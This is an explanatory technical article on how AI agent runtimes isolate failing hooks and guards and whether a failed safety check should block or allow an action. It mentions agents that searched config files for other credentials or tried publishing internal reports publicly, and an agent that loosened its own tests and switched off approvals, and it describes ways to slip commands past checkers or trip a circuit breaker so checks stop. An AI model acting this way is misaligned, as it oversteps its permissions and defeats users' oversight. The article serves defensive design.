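# Error isolation and fail-safe state handling in agent software runtimes

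## What can fail in an agent runtime, and why does it matter for safety?

A language model only produces text. An agent runtime, which some papers call a harness, is the program around the model that acts on that text. It sends the model a request, runs the tools the model calls, feeds back the results, and repeats until the task ends. Most runtimes also let outsiders attach their own code, which can fail like any other code. A company might use such code to log what its agents do or to forbid certain commands.

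Error isolation means confining such a breakage so that the rest of the runtime keeps working. That is enough for most add-ons, but if the broken piece was enforcing a safety rule, the agent keeps acting without that rule. Fail-safe state handling concerns what the runtime should do in that case, and how it preserves approvals, refusals and limits when it crashes or restarts.

### One turn of the agent loop

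Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a step-by-step account of the loop in its coding agent, Claude Code, in documentation of 22 November 2026. One turn goes roughly like this:

1. The runtime builds a request from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call names a tool and gives its arguments. Nothing has happened yet.
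3. The runtime decides whether each call may run. It consults its permission rules and any attached checks, and it may ask the user.
4. The runtime runs the tools that passed and collects their output.
5. The runtime adds the results to the conversation, and the next request carries them.

The loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls. In Anthropic's worked example, the user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. In the second turn it reads the source file and the test file, and in the third it edits the source and runs the tests again. The fourth reply is plain text, so the runtime ends the loop. GitHub's undated page *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for the Copilot command-line agent, with exactly one model call per iteration.

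Step 3 matters most for safety. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treats the model as untrusted, so the model's reply is a request and the runtime decides whether to act on it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) places much of the practical attack surface in the runtime because web pages, files and tool outputs enter the model's context, and the runtime turns the model's output into operations. Its example is a reported vulnerability in the code editor Cursor when connected to a Supabase database. The agent treated text typed by ordinary users like commands from a trusted source, so an outsider could use the agent's permissions to act on the database.

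### Where extensions attach

An extension is code added to a runtime from outside its core. The most common kind is the hook, which *SemaClaw* (2026) defines as a callback registered against a named event, such as the start of a task or the moment before a tool runs. When the event occurs, the runtime calls the hook, which may log, change or block the event. Runtimes differ in how many events hooks can be registered for. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* (undated) lists events before and after each agent invocation, model call and tool execution.

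A tool server attaches at step 4. It is a separate program that offers tools to the agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

A checker attaches at step 3. The one in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) intercepts each proposed tool call, receives the call, its arguments, and the agent's current plan, and returns one of three verdicts: pass, block, or corrective feedback. If the agent keeps proposing a bad call until its retries run out, the checker blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. Anthropic's hooks reference for Claude Code (25 November 2026) allows a checker to be a shell command, a web service, a tool on an MCP server, a single question to a second model, or a whole second agent. All of these can fail, and the last two can fail in the ways that language models do.

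Plugins are packages that can bundle several of these pieces. In the same version of Claude Code, a plugin can also register functions that run inside the runtime's own process. If a separate program crashes, the runtime keeps running and can detect the failure, but faulty code inside the process can crash the loop too unless the runtime isolates it. *FreeForm Harness* (2026), which describes an agent runtime for mobile devices, lists fault isolation among the essential parts of its core, on the grounds that one faulty plugin install or stop could otherwise crash the whole process.

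### A coding agent with three extensions

A coding agent might have a formatter, a logger and a command checker. Anthropic's guide to hooks (5 November 2026) contains working versions of all three. The formatter tidies a file's layout after every edit. The logger appends each shell command to a text file. The command checker runs before each shell command and blocks any that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and its contents without asking for confirmation.

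Suppose the agent tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`. Claude Code starts the logger and the checker in parallel. The logger records the command and exits with code 0, which neither approves nor refuses it. The checker exits with code 2, which refuses it. The runtime waits for both, applies the more restrictive result, blocks the command and passes the checker's reason to the model. The log still lists the command, so readers can't assume that every logged command ran.

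### How an extension fails

An extension can fail in five ways, and the runtime can detect some much more easily than others. The command checker shows all five.

| Failure | Example | What the runtime can detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not start | The settings file gives the wrong path to the script | An error when it tries to start the script |
| Crashes | The script hits a bug and exits with code 1 | The exit code |
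| Hangs | The script waits for a policy server that never replies | Silence, until a deadline passes |
| Returns malformed output | The script prints a JSON object with a missing quotation mark | A parsing error |
| Returns a plausible wrong answer | The script looks for `rm -rf` and passes `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing | Nothing |

Anthropic's list of hook failures covers the first four rows of the table, plus failed connections and error responses from web services. Even those four failures are less clear-cut than they appear in the table.

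Sometimes the runtime never tries to start an extension, so it gets no error. Claude Code, for example, decides which tools a hook applies to by matching names. It reads the pattern `mcp__memory` as one exact name, which no tool has, although the pattern looks as though it covers every tool on the server called "memory". A checker with this mistake never runs and never produces an error. Similarly, the formatter runs only after the agent uses the file-editing tools, so a file that the agent rewrites through a shell command stays unformatted.

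An exit code alone doesn't always show whether a hook has refused an action or crashed. Claude Code reads 0 as success, 2 as a refusal and, with some exceptions, any other code as a failure of the hook. But the usual Unix code for failure is 1, so an author might write `exit 1` to mean "refuse this command". If the hook prints nothing else, Claude Code treats each refusal as a failure of the hook. A failure can also look like a refusal. For hooks that run when the agent is about to finish, Claude Code treats code 2 as a failure if the hook printed nothing else and its error text mentions a missing file.

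A hang gives the runtime even less information, because a slow checker and a dead one look identical from outside. Joshi notes the same problem with model providers, where a model that is thinking looks the same on screen as a provider that has become unavailable. The runtime can only set a deadline and treat silence beyond it as failure, and any deadline will sometimes cut off a checker that was about to refuse. A refusal can also arrive too late if the checker leaves its decision to a background process and exits. Claude Code stops reading shortly after the checker exits, so a refusal that the background process prints later does not block the command.

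A runtime can detect malformed output only where it expects a particular format. Claude Code accepts plain text from a command hook as normal output, so under its documented rules, it would treat a checker that printed only the word "deny" and exited with code 0 as having no objection. The problem is worse with model-based checkers, because a model may put its verdict inside a paragraph of explanation or leave it out. Joshi lists malformed answers from model-based hooks as an unresolved case in his own runtime. His catalogue is based on building that runtime and informally testing ten other programs, so it is decent evidence that the problem exists but little evidence of how common it is.

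The remaining failure is a plausible wrong answer. The checker started, finished on time and returned a well-formed but wrong verdict. Joshi classifies many such errors as "two readers", meaning that two components interpret the same thing differently. Here, the checker searches the command for a string of characters, while the shell interprets what the command does.

Tool results can also be wrong without any visible error, and an extension can be the cause. In releases of Anthropic's Agent SDK (its kit for building agents on the same loop) that have the `updatedToolOutput` field, a hook can replace a tool's output before the model reads it. A buggy hook could therefore give the model a false result even when the tool ran correctly. Relying on the model to notice seems unwise. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) cites work by Yang and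 colleagues (2026) in which agents adopted corrupted tool results even after questioning them, and work by Sethi and colleagues (2026) in which agents invented values mainly when nothing signalled that the tool had failed.

That paper's remedy is for the runtime to test results against invariants, which are properties that any correct result must have. For example, a count should equal the length of the list it counts. The runtime withholds a result that breaks an exact check, but only attaches a warning to one that fails a learned check. This catches some wrong answers, but only where there is a property to test. The paper's evaluation includes questions whose answers are counts and lists, where such properties are easy to state, but a checker's verdict on a shell command gives the runtime much less to test.

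### Observers and guards

How much a failure matters depends on what the extension is for. An observer records or reacts to events but doesn't control whether an action goes ahead. A guard is an extension or built-in check whose result determines whether an action may go ahead. The command checker is a guard, and the logger is an observer. The formatter is also an observer, even though it changes files, because it acts only after the edit has happened.

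The runtime often can't tell a logger from a checker by the way each hook attaches. In Anthropic's example, both are shell scripts registered on the same event, which fires just before a shell command runs. *SemaClaw* likewise runs an audit log, a monitoring feed and a block on deleting protected files through one hook mechanism. These scripts differ in what their author meant them to do, and the runtime can't infer that when a script crashes on its first line.

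Now let each of the three crash while the loop carries on.

If the formatter crashes, the user gets an untidy file. Running the formatter by hand repairs it completely, an hour or a week later.

If the logger crashes, every command still runs as before, so the agent's actions are no more dangerous, but the record has a gap. That may be serious for a company that keeps the log for compliance, especially since a gap looks the same as a period with no activity. Someone may be able to reconstruct the missing lines from the stored conversation, if the runtime kept it.

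If the command checker crashes, its rule is no longer enforced, and the next `rm -rf` goes straight to the remaining permission checks. Those checks may still stop it. In Claude Code, a hook that returns no decision does not approve the command, and the runtime may still ask the user. But people often write such a checker so that they can approve shell commands in advance and leave the agent unattended. In that setup nothing else blocks the command, and restarting the checker afterward does not restore the deleted files. Claude Code does show an error notice in the transcript, which helps if someone is reading it. Otherwise the session looks normal, and even a little smoother than usual, because the agent meets no refusals.

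### Failing open, failing closed and failing safe

A guard fails open if the action goes ahead when the guard breaks. Anthropic (25 November 2026) warns that Claude Code fails open on most events by default, so a policy hook with a wrong path or a crashing script "lets everything through". *Airlock* (2026) notes that the before-tool-call hook in CrewAI 1.15.28, another agent framework, also generally fails open on errors.

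A guard fails closed if the runtime blocks the action when the guard breaks. Claude Code 2.1.295 and later offer this as a setting for individual hooks. If the setting is on and the command checker's script is missing, the runtime blocks even `ls`, which only lists the files in a directory.

Fail-safe is a broader idea, in which a system that fails moves to the state its designers expect to do the least harm. That is often, but not always, the blocked state. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from entering but lets people leave in an emergency. Similarly, if a coding agent's checker fails just as the agent is about to stop a runaway process that is filling the disk, blocking every command would be the more harmful choice.

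The phrase "fail-safe defaults" comes from a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who credit E. Glaser with suggesting the principle in 1965. They argue that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it, because a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a mechanism that lists what to forbid usually lets something through, and may go unnoticed in normal use. The command checker lists what to forbid, so when it crashes, it lets commands through and the failure may go unnoticed.

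A guard also depends on safety-relevant state, which is the set of stored facts that limit what the agent may do: approvals, refusals, stop orders, budgets and permission modes. If the runtime loses a spending cap when it restarts, the code that checks spending against the cap can't stop the agent from overspending, even if that code has no faults. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes how such facts can also be lost without any component breaking. An agent that can edit its own configuration first loosens a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval that governed that tool.

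When the checker that enforces a user's rule crashes, the runtime can stop the agent or let it continue, and both options have drawbacks for the user. Suppose the checker crashes forty edits into a long refactoring job. Stopping would leave the job half-finished because of an unrelated fault. The agent could keep working without enforcing the rule, but the next command may be the one the user wrote the rule for.

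## How can a runtime keep running when an extension breaks?

When a checker crashes, the runtime can choose between stopping and continuing only if the crash hasn't brought it down too. Builders use five techniques to protect the runtime: catching exceptions, setting deadlines, checking output, running the extension in a separate process, and running it in a sandbox. The later techniques generally contain more kinds of failure, but they don't replace the earlier ones. For example, a sandboxed checker can still hang, so it also needs a deadline.

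### Catching exceptions

When code hits an error it can't handle, most programming languages raise an exception, which passes up through the calling functions until one of them catches it. If none does, the program usually ends. The simplest form of isolation is therefore to wrap every call to an extension in code that catches exceptions. If a formatter extension raises an exception because a file has disappeared, the runtime records the error and keeps running.

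The wrapper has to cover every path. Joshi describes a usage-limit error that occurs at the start of a turn, outside the code that handles the turn, and crashes the engine that runs the loop. In another of his cases, an exception escapes from the loop, so the closing hooks don't run and the runtime doesn't record why the turn ended. A runtime can also handle an error locally and store the turn as "completed", so the history doesn't show the failure.

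Catching an exception doesn't undo the changes an extension made before it failed. If the formatter empties a file and crashes before writing the tidy version, the file stays empty. A function that shares the runtime's memory may also have changed the runtime's own data. This matters in OpenClaw, an agent runtime that people can use through chat channels, because its hooks run inside its own process. OpenClaw's *Hook reference* (26 October 2026) tells plugin authors to return their changes explicitly instead of editing the event object in place, but faulty code can still edit it.

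### Deadlines

The runtime starts a timer with each call and stops waiting when the timer expires, because a function that never returns may not raise an exception for a handler to catch.

A hook in OpenClaw can keep running and causing side effects after its deadline expires, because it receives no cancellation signal tied to that deadline. A slow formatter could resume a minute later and overwrite a file that the agent has since edited. OpenClaw protects some of its own data against late writes. Every write to the stored conversation must carry the identifier of the current run, so a run that a newer one has replaced can't add stale text, according to OpenClaw's documentation of 23 October 2026. Files in the user's project have no such protection. Joshi found a similar problem with shell commands in his own runtime. The runtime reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed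 out, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held the turn open for 45 seconds.

The timer may also never fire. A JavaScript program usually runs on an event loop, a single thread that takes tasks from a queue and runs each one until it gives up control. A hook waiting for a network reply has given up control, so the timer can fire, but a hook stuck in an endless loop keeps the timer's task waiting in the queue. OpenClaw warns that a timeout "cannot interrupt synchronous JavaScript". The stuck hook also freezes every other session on that thread and any watchdog that shares it.

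Deadlines also depend on which time the runtime counts. Joshi lists cases in which time the computer spends asleep uses up the budget, or in which the runtime treats time spent waiting for a slow reader as silence from the provider. OpenClaw pauses a run's time budget while the run waits for a person's approval. It also sets a second deadline for some model requests, at twice the normal idle limit, because a provider can keep a connection alive with empty messages without making progress.

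### Checking the output

Once a reply arrives, the runtime can check its format and size before using it. A tool server that returns an enormous log could fill the model's context. The runtime can cut the log off, which loses the rest, or save it to a file and give the model a short preview and the file's location. Joshi recommends that every result the model receives be limited in size but never empty, since a model may mistake an empty result for a failure. His runtime replaces an empty result with a sentence saying that the tool completed with no output.

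Cutting off a guard's answer is riskier, because the missing part might contain a rejection. If the guard is a tool on an MCP server and Claude Code can't read its answer, Claude Code blocks the tool call. Anthropic (25 November 2026) advises making the answer smaller.

Neither check catches incorrect text that is formatted correctly. Some Claude Code hooks, such as those that run at the start of a session, print plain text that Claude Code adds to the model's context. Suppose one of these hooks prints the wrong name for the current code branch. The text is short and valid, so Claude Code adds it, and later requests include it until compaction or a new session removes it. Fixing or restarting the hook doesn't remove the wrong name from the conversation.

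### A separate process

Running an extension in a separate process contains crashes, endless loops and memory corruption that an exception handler can't, because the operating system gives each process its own memory and can kill one without killing the others. Claude Code runs command hooks this way. The runtime starts the script, passes it the event as text, reads its output and exit code, and cancels it at the deadline. On macOS and Linux, it also starts the script without access to the user's terminal, so a broken hook can't scramble the display by sending control codes directly to it.

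An extension running in its own process can still damage shared files. Claude Code starts hooks in the current directory, so a buggy formatter can delete the project. Hooks also receive most of Claude Code's environment variables, which may include credentials. A hook may start other programs that keep running after it stops, so a well-designed runtime kills the whole process group, meaning the hook and the processes it launched.

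Starting a process for each event takes time, which is one reason to run extensions inside the runtime instead. Claude Code lets extension authors filter events before a process starts, so a checker for `rm` commands doesn't start when the agent runs `npm test`. But Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort and recommends the permission system for rules that must always hold.

The idea of letting a component crash and then restarting it comes largely from Erlang, a language Ericsson developed for telephone switches in the 1980s. Erlang programs consist of small processes that share no memory, and processes called supervisors restart the ones that crash. If a process crashes too often within a set period, its supervisor also stops and passes the failure to the supervisor above it. An agent runtime could supervise a tool server the same way. However, a restart restores only what the component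 can rebuild, so a checker that kept its count of deletions in memory would start again from zero.

### A sandbox

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and system functions a process can use. A logger that is allowed to write to only one log file can't delete the project, whatever bug it has. The formatter is harder to confine because it needs write access to the source files, so a bug in it can still corrupt them.

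The rules also have gaps. Joshi holds that a sandbox protecting a file must block renaming as well as writing, for both the file and the folders above it. Otherwise a program could move the protected folder aside and put a new one in its place. He says he believes this rule is right but hasn't fully tested it. A sandbox also doesn't make a checker's verdicts correct, so a perfectly confined checker can still approve `rm -r -f`.

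In 1993, Robert Wahbe and colleagues showed that an extension can be partly confined even when it shares a process with its host. Their method, software fault isolation, gives an untrusted extension its own region of memory and rewrites its machine code so that it can't write or jump outside that region. This avoids the delay of switching between processes. WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted code inside browsers and servers, uses related techniques. Confining memory doesn't stop an endless loop, though, so the host still needs a way to interrupt the extension.

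### A hook dispatcher

The part of the runtime that calls hooks, the dispatcher, can combine these techniques in a few lines:

```
dispatch(event):
    for each observer, in parallel, without waiting:
        record(event, observer, call(observer, event))

    for each guard, in priority order:
        outcome = call(guard, event)
        record(event, guard, outcome)
        if outcome is REFUSED:
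            return BLOCK
        if outcome is FAILED and guard.on_failure is "block":
            return BLOCK

    return CONTINUE        # go on to the other permission checks

call(extension, event):
    try:
        process = start(extension, copy of event)
        reply = read(process, extension.deadline, extension.max_bytes)
        return parse(reply, extension.format)
    catch any error:
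        return FAILED(reason)   # no start, crash, timeout, too large, malformed
    finally:
        kill the process and its children, if it started
```

Observers can run in parallel because nothing waits for their answers. Guards run in order, so one refusal ends the check early. Each extension gets its own copy of the event, so it can't alter what the next one receives. The dispatcher records each guard's outcome before acting on it, so a later crash doesn't erase the reason for a refusal. If a checker fails to start, crashes, hangs or returns malformed output, `call` produces `FAILED` with a reason, but if the checker returns a plausible wrong answer, `call` passes it on as an ordinary verdict.

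The field `on_failure` determines whether the action goes ahead after a guard fails. The isolation code works the same way with either setting.

### OpenClaw's hook runner

OpenClaw's runner follows much the same plan without the process boundary. Observers run concurrently and the runner ignores what they return. Guards run one after another until one blocks. Its default responses to an exception or timeout, as of 26 October 2026, depend on where the hook attaches:

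| Where the hook runs | Default deadline per hook | What happens on failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before an agent run, a tool call or an installation | 15 seconds | OpenClaw blocks the action |
| Before an outgoing message, while building a prompt, or before the final answer | 15 seconds | OpenClaw logs the error, skips that hook and keeps the other results |
| After an agent run, or around compaction | 30 seconds | OpenClaw logs the error and continues |
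| After a tool call, and most other asynchronous points | None unless someone sets one | OpenClaw logs the error and continues |
| Just before storing a tool result (synchronous) | None | OpenClaw logs the error and ignores the hook's result |

OpenClaw treats a hook as a guard or an observer depending on where it attaches. The rule is predictable, but it handles crashes wrongly when an author attaches a hook at the wrong point. A logger attached before tool calls blocks commands when it crashes. A filter that removes passwords from outgoing messages lets the original message through when it crashes, even though a working filter can cancel delivery. OpenClaw warns authors not to rely on delivery hooks to enforce policy.

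Delays also add up when guards run in order, so four guards that each take their full 15 seconds without blocking would hold up a tool call for a minute. According to OpenClaw, a rewrite from one hook generally doesn't change the event that later hooks receive. Unless the tool-call hook is an exception, a later checker could approve the original command while the tool runs the rewritten one.

According to the documentation, if a function running inside OpenClaw's process throws an exception, the runner catches it and applies the table. If the function hangs while waiting for something, the runner stops waiting at the deadline, if there is one, though the function may finish later. If it hangs in synchronous code, no hook deadline can interrupt it.

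### Command hooks and mods in Claude Code

Claude Code runs command hooks in parallel, so the delay is as long as the slowest hook takes. When more than 12 of the matching hooks use a model, the extra ones wait their turn, and each one's deadline starts only when it begins running.

In Anthropic's terminology, a mod is a plugin that supplies hooks as JavaScript functions. According to the *Claude Code Docs* (22 November 2026), these in-process functions can observe, rewrite or answer tool calls, so a mod can act as a guard.

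The guarantees for command hooks don't automatically apply to mods. A function has no exit code, and Claude Code can kill one without killing its own process only if it runs the function on a separate thread. Anthropic covers mods in a separate guide, so the rules on exit codes and cancellation in its hooks reference don't establish what happens when a mod throws or hangs. The reference does cover callback functions in programs built on Anthropic's Agent SDK. If one exceeds its deadline, the tool call doesn't run. An author who needs to be sure the runtime can cancel a hung checker should write it as a command hook.

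Letta Code, another coding agent, puts even more inside the process. Letta's *Mods* (undated) describes fully trusted code that can add tools, event hooks and permission policies, and encourages users to have the agent write it. A bug in a mod could damage both the loop and the rules meant to limit it.

### One result for every tool call

If a guard blocks a tool call or a tool server crashes halfway through one, the runtime must still return a result to the model. Joshi's rule (card T2 in his catalogue) is that every call the model issues gets exactly one result, matched by the call's identifier. The runtime must also show the user exactly one final status (finished, failed or not run) for every call they saw start.

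Suppose the model makes three calls in one reply: A runs the tests, B reads a file and C deletes a directory. B finishes first. A runtime that assigns each result to the oldest open call would attach B's file to A. The checker for C then crashes and the runtime blocks the deletion, so C needs a result recording that it did not run. Then the user presses Stop while A is still running, so A needs a result too. The runtime can handle all three cases with a table that maps each call's identifier to one final state.

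Without a result for C, the model can't determine whether the directory still exists, and some providers reject a conversation that contains an unanswered call. It is also harmful for a call to have two conflicting results, one reporting failure and the other success. This can happen when a provider retries a reply and reuses the identifiers from the abandoned attempt, or when a command finishes after the runtime has reported a timeout. For the timeout case, Joshi's solution is to tell the model that the command has moved to the background, then send a separate notice when it ends.

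Joshi counted 21 distinct ways for a call to end in his own runtime, which suggests that builders who handle endings one by one will miss some. The rule passed his tests, but the evidence comes from scripted model replies in one program.

### Retries that multiply

Retrying is a sensible response to a brief network fault. The trouble starts when several layers retry without knowing about each other.

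Suppose the command checker sends each command to a second model for a verdict, and that model's service is down. The network library tries each request three times, the checker calls the library three times before giving up, and the dispatcher runs the checker three times. One shell command then produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. If each request waits 20 seconds for a reply, the command is stuck for nine minutes, plus any pauses between attempts. If the service is overloaded, it also receives 27 requests when one would have been enough to show that it was busy.

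Card F1 addresses this with two rules. The runtime must limit the total time and number of attempts for each failure episode, which lasts from the first failure until an answer arrives. No layer may retry a failure that another layer has already retried. In Joshi's preferred design, a single function takes the error type, the attempts so far and the time elapsed, and returns one action. If only the network library may retry in the example above, the outage results in three requests and a one-minute delay.

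Joshi's own runtime follows the first rule and breaks the second. It makes up to 18 requests, three in each of six rounds. When he simulated an overloaded provider, the cap on rounds ended the episode after about 260 seconds, while the screen still showed a ten-minute deadline.

Some failed requests shouldn't be retried. One runtime never repeats a request that failed because of a wrong password or a malformed message, since it would presumably fail again. Retrying a tool call with side effects needs more caution, because the first attempt may have, for example, sent an e-mail before the connection dropped.

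The layers' deadlines must also be compatible. A checker with three ten-second attempts would reach OpenClaw's default 15-second limit during the second attempt.

### Switching off an extension that keeps failing

Even with good isolation, an extension that always fails wastes time on each call. If an agent makes 200 edits and waits ten seconds after each for a formatter that always hangs, it loses more than half an hour.

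A circuit breaker, a pattern that Michael Nygard popularised in his 2007 book *Release It!*, stops the runtime from calling an extension that keeps failing. After, say, three failures in a row, the breaker opens, and the runtime skips the extension for the next five minutes instead of waiting for it. The runtime then makes one trial call. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and normal service resumes; otherwise, the runtime skips the extension for another five minutes. An open breaker blocks calls as an open switch blocks current, which doesn't by itself mean that the runtime fails open.

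Skipping a failing extension has almost no downside if it is a formatter, but if it is a guard, someone has to decide what happens to the actions it would have checked. If the runtime skips the command checker while its breaker is open, the rule against `rm -rf` isn't enforced for at least five minutes. Whoever chose the breaker's threshold made that decision in advance, perhaps with formatters in mind. The runtime could instead stop calling the checker and block the commands it covers. This avoids waiting on the broken checker and keeps the rule in force, but the agent can't run even harmless commands until the checker recovers, unless a simpler check or a person takes over.

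Skipping a guard is especially risky because the agent's own behaviour can trigger the failures. Suppose the checker crashes on very long commands. Three such crashes would open the breaker, and the next command could delete a directory unchecked. The agent could cause this by accident while generating long scripts, or someone who can plant text in a file the agent reads could try to cause it on purpose.

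If the checker approves `ls` in the trial call, that shows it starts and answers, but not that it still enforces the rule. A better trial would send it a command it must refuse, without ever passing that command to the shell.

Limits that protect the runtime can also disable safeguards by accident. In Claude Code 2.1.304 and later, skills (packaged instructions for the agent) can register at most 1,024 hooks per source during a session. A skill that exceeds the cap still runs, but without any of its hooks, and the runtime records this in the debug log. Anthropic's example of a skill hook is a security check that runs before each shell command, so the cap could remove that kind of protection.

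In Claude Code, a user can disable all hooks except those an administrator has put in managed settings. A circuit breaker could follow the same principle by turning off observers automatically but requiring an administrator's permission to skip a guard.

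## Should an action go ahead when the check on it has failed?

The choice comes down to comparing two expected costs. Let q be the chance that the action is harmful given that the check on it failed, H the cost of the harm, and B the cost of blocking a harmless action. A guard that fails open has an expected cost of qH, because only harmful actions do damage. A guard that fails closed has an expected cost of (1 − q)B, because a block is wasted only on a harmless action. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

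q / (1 − q) > B / H

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless block costs the user $2 of waiting and a wrongly deleted directory costs $5,000 of lost work. B/H is then 1/2,500, so the runtime should block once q exceeds about 1 in 2,500. If a guard only checks the wording of commit messages, and a bad message costs $1 to fix while a needless block still costs $2, the runtime should let the commit through unless more than two-thirds of the messages are bad.

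Other safeguards also affect the calculation. If a later permission check would stop nine out of ten harmful commands, the expected harm falls by 90% and the threshold rises to about 1 in 250.

The answer differs so much between guards that a single rule for the whole runtime will be wrong for some of them. Claude Code users can avoid this by setting `onFailure` separately for each hook. jan-agent's *Error Strategy*, a design not yet implemented, gives each hook a similar switch called `fail_open()`. It is on by default, so a guard fails open unless its author turns the switch off.

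### Why q may be higher during a failure

q is the share of harmful commands among those on which the checker failed, which may differ from the share among all commands. Suppose a builder finds from old logs that 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, well under the threshold. If the checker fails ten times as often on harmful commands as on harmless ones, q is about 1 in 1,000, and the runtime should block the command.

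There is decent reason to expect a link between failed checks and unwanted actions, because strange commands are more likely both to crash a checker and to do something the user didn't want. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, badly formed quotation marks turned a command into one that wiped a whole drive. The same quotation marks could plausibly confuse a checker.

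A single fault in the agent's environment can also break the checker while pushing the agent towards riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another Anthropic incident, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A network outage could cause that kind of improvisation and also take down a checker that runs on a remote server. The two incidents are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of q for an agent runtime.

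Finally, someone who wants a forbidden action to go through has a reason to make the check fail, and failing closed removes that reason.

### When a refusal helps the task

If a forbidden action would have ruined the task, blocking it gives the agent another chance to do the task properly. The cost rule doesn't account for this benefit, because it treats blocking only as a loss the user accepts for safety.

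*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model handles bookings for a simulated customer. The model has to follow the airline's written rules, but the booking tools don't enforce them, so a tool will cancel a non-refundable ticket if the request is well formed. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool returning an error.

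Four gates sit in front of the tools. Each is a small program that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates change nothing and don't call a model. One rejects cancellations that the rules forbid. The other three cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records that the agent hasn't read.

GPT-4o mini completed 29.6% of 250 trials without the gates and 42.0% with them. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many trials gave 30.8% and 43.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the estimated share of tasks it would complete five times out of five from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't replicate that result, and the confidence interval for the gain nearly reaches zero.

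Most of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which made 161 rejections across the audited runs, all of them correct. The baggage gate made 42 rejections, 40 of which blocked a change that the correct solution includes. On retail tasks, where the tools already enforce the rules, adding a set of gates did not help (62.5% without, 57.8% with, a difference that could be noise). The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because the airline results cover only one airline and Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them.

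The experiment measures the benefit of a working gate, which gives an estimate of what is lost when a gate fails. If a gate raises an exception, the code lets the call through to avoid new false blocks. That looks like the wrong choice for the cancellation gate, whose rejections were all correct and which produced most of the benefit. For the baggage gate, though, a crash would probably have done less damage than normal operation. A builder can't sensibly choose a gate's failure policy without knowing how often its rejections are correct.

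### The case against blocking everywhere

Suppose a runtime passes each tool call through five guards, and each guard is available 99.9% of the time. A run of 200 tool calls requires 1,000 guard checks. If guard failures are independent and every failure blocks the call, the chance that a run has no such blocks is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In the other 63% of runs, at least one call is blocked because a guard was unavailable, regardless of what the agent was doing.

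Retrying each failed guard once nearly eliminates false blocks, provided the two attempts fail independently. Both attempts fail once in a million calls, so about 99.9% of runs finish without a false block.

Real failures are often not independent. If the settings file gives the wrong path to the checker, the second attempt will fail too. A guard with 99.9% availability could also work all month except for one 43-minute outage. Most runs would be unaffected, but a run during the outage would have every call blocked, and retrying immediately wouldn't help. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* warns that even several copies of the guard can fail together if they share a machine or a power supply.

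A false block does less damage if the run can continue. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model-based classifier reviews risky tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic measured that it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so only about 45% of runs with 200 harmless actions would avoid a false block. Anthropic argues that this is tolerable because the classifier returns a reason and the agent usually finds another way. The argument is weaker for a guard that has failed, because the agent's next attempt goes through the same broken guard.

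People may also respond to too many interruptions by turning the protection off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports from the product's usage data that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks skipped. When a command fails inside a sandbox, some runtimes offer to rerun it outside, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

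The habit of bypassing safety checks is much older than coding agents. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association, describes a survey in which about 1,000 safety experts estimated that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had protective devices that had been disabled or bypassed. One motive was to work faster.

This evidence all concerns guards that were working but got in the way. It doesn't measure how users react when a broken guard blocks them, though they are unlikely to be more patient. A user who permanently turns off a guard after an afternoon of being blocked loses more protection than if the guard had failed open for a few minutes.

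### Between blocking and allowing

Retrying a failed check takes less work than any other response. The retry should come after a short pause and finish within the guard's deadline, and one is usually enough.

If the retry fails too, the runtime can fall back on a simpler check that has fewer ways to break. For the command checker, this might be a short list of exact permitted commands, such as `git status`, kept inside the runtime itself. Filters that search for dangerous text have a poor record. Zhong and colleagues count 52 reports in which filters on command text missed what a command would do, since there are many ways to do the same thing, such as deleting a file with `rm`, `unlink` or Python. Approving a program with any arguments isn't safe either, because attackers have used arguments to make approved programs write files and run code.

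In read-only mode, the agent can read and search but can't change anything. Auto mode already has most of what this requires. Tools that only read or search files skip the classifier, so in principle they can keep working if it fails. This lets a long investigation continue with little downside. But reading is risky when the agent has access to secrets. Leaks made up 17% of the operations in the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed. A read-only mode should therefore exclude credential files and block outgoing network traffic. It should also exclude most shell commands, since even a routine build can run a script that changes files.

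### Asking a person

The runtime can fall back on asking a person to decide, but evidence suggests that people often don't review such requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

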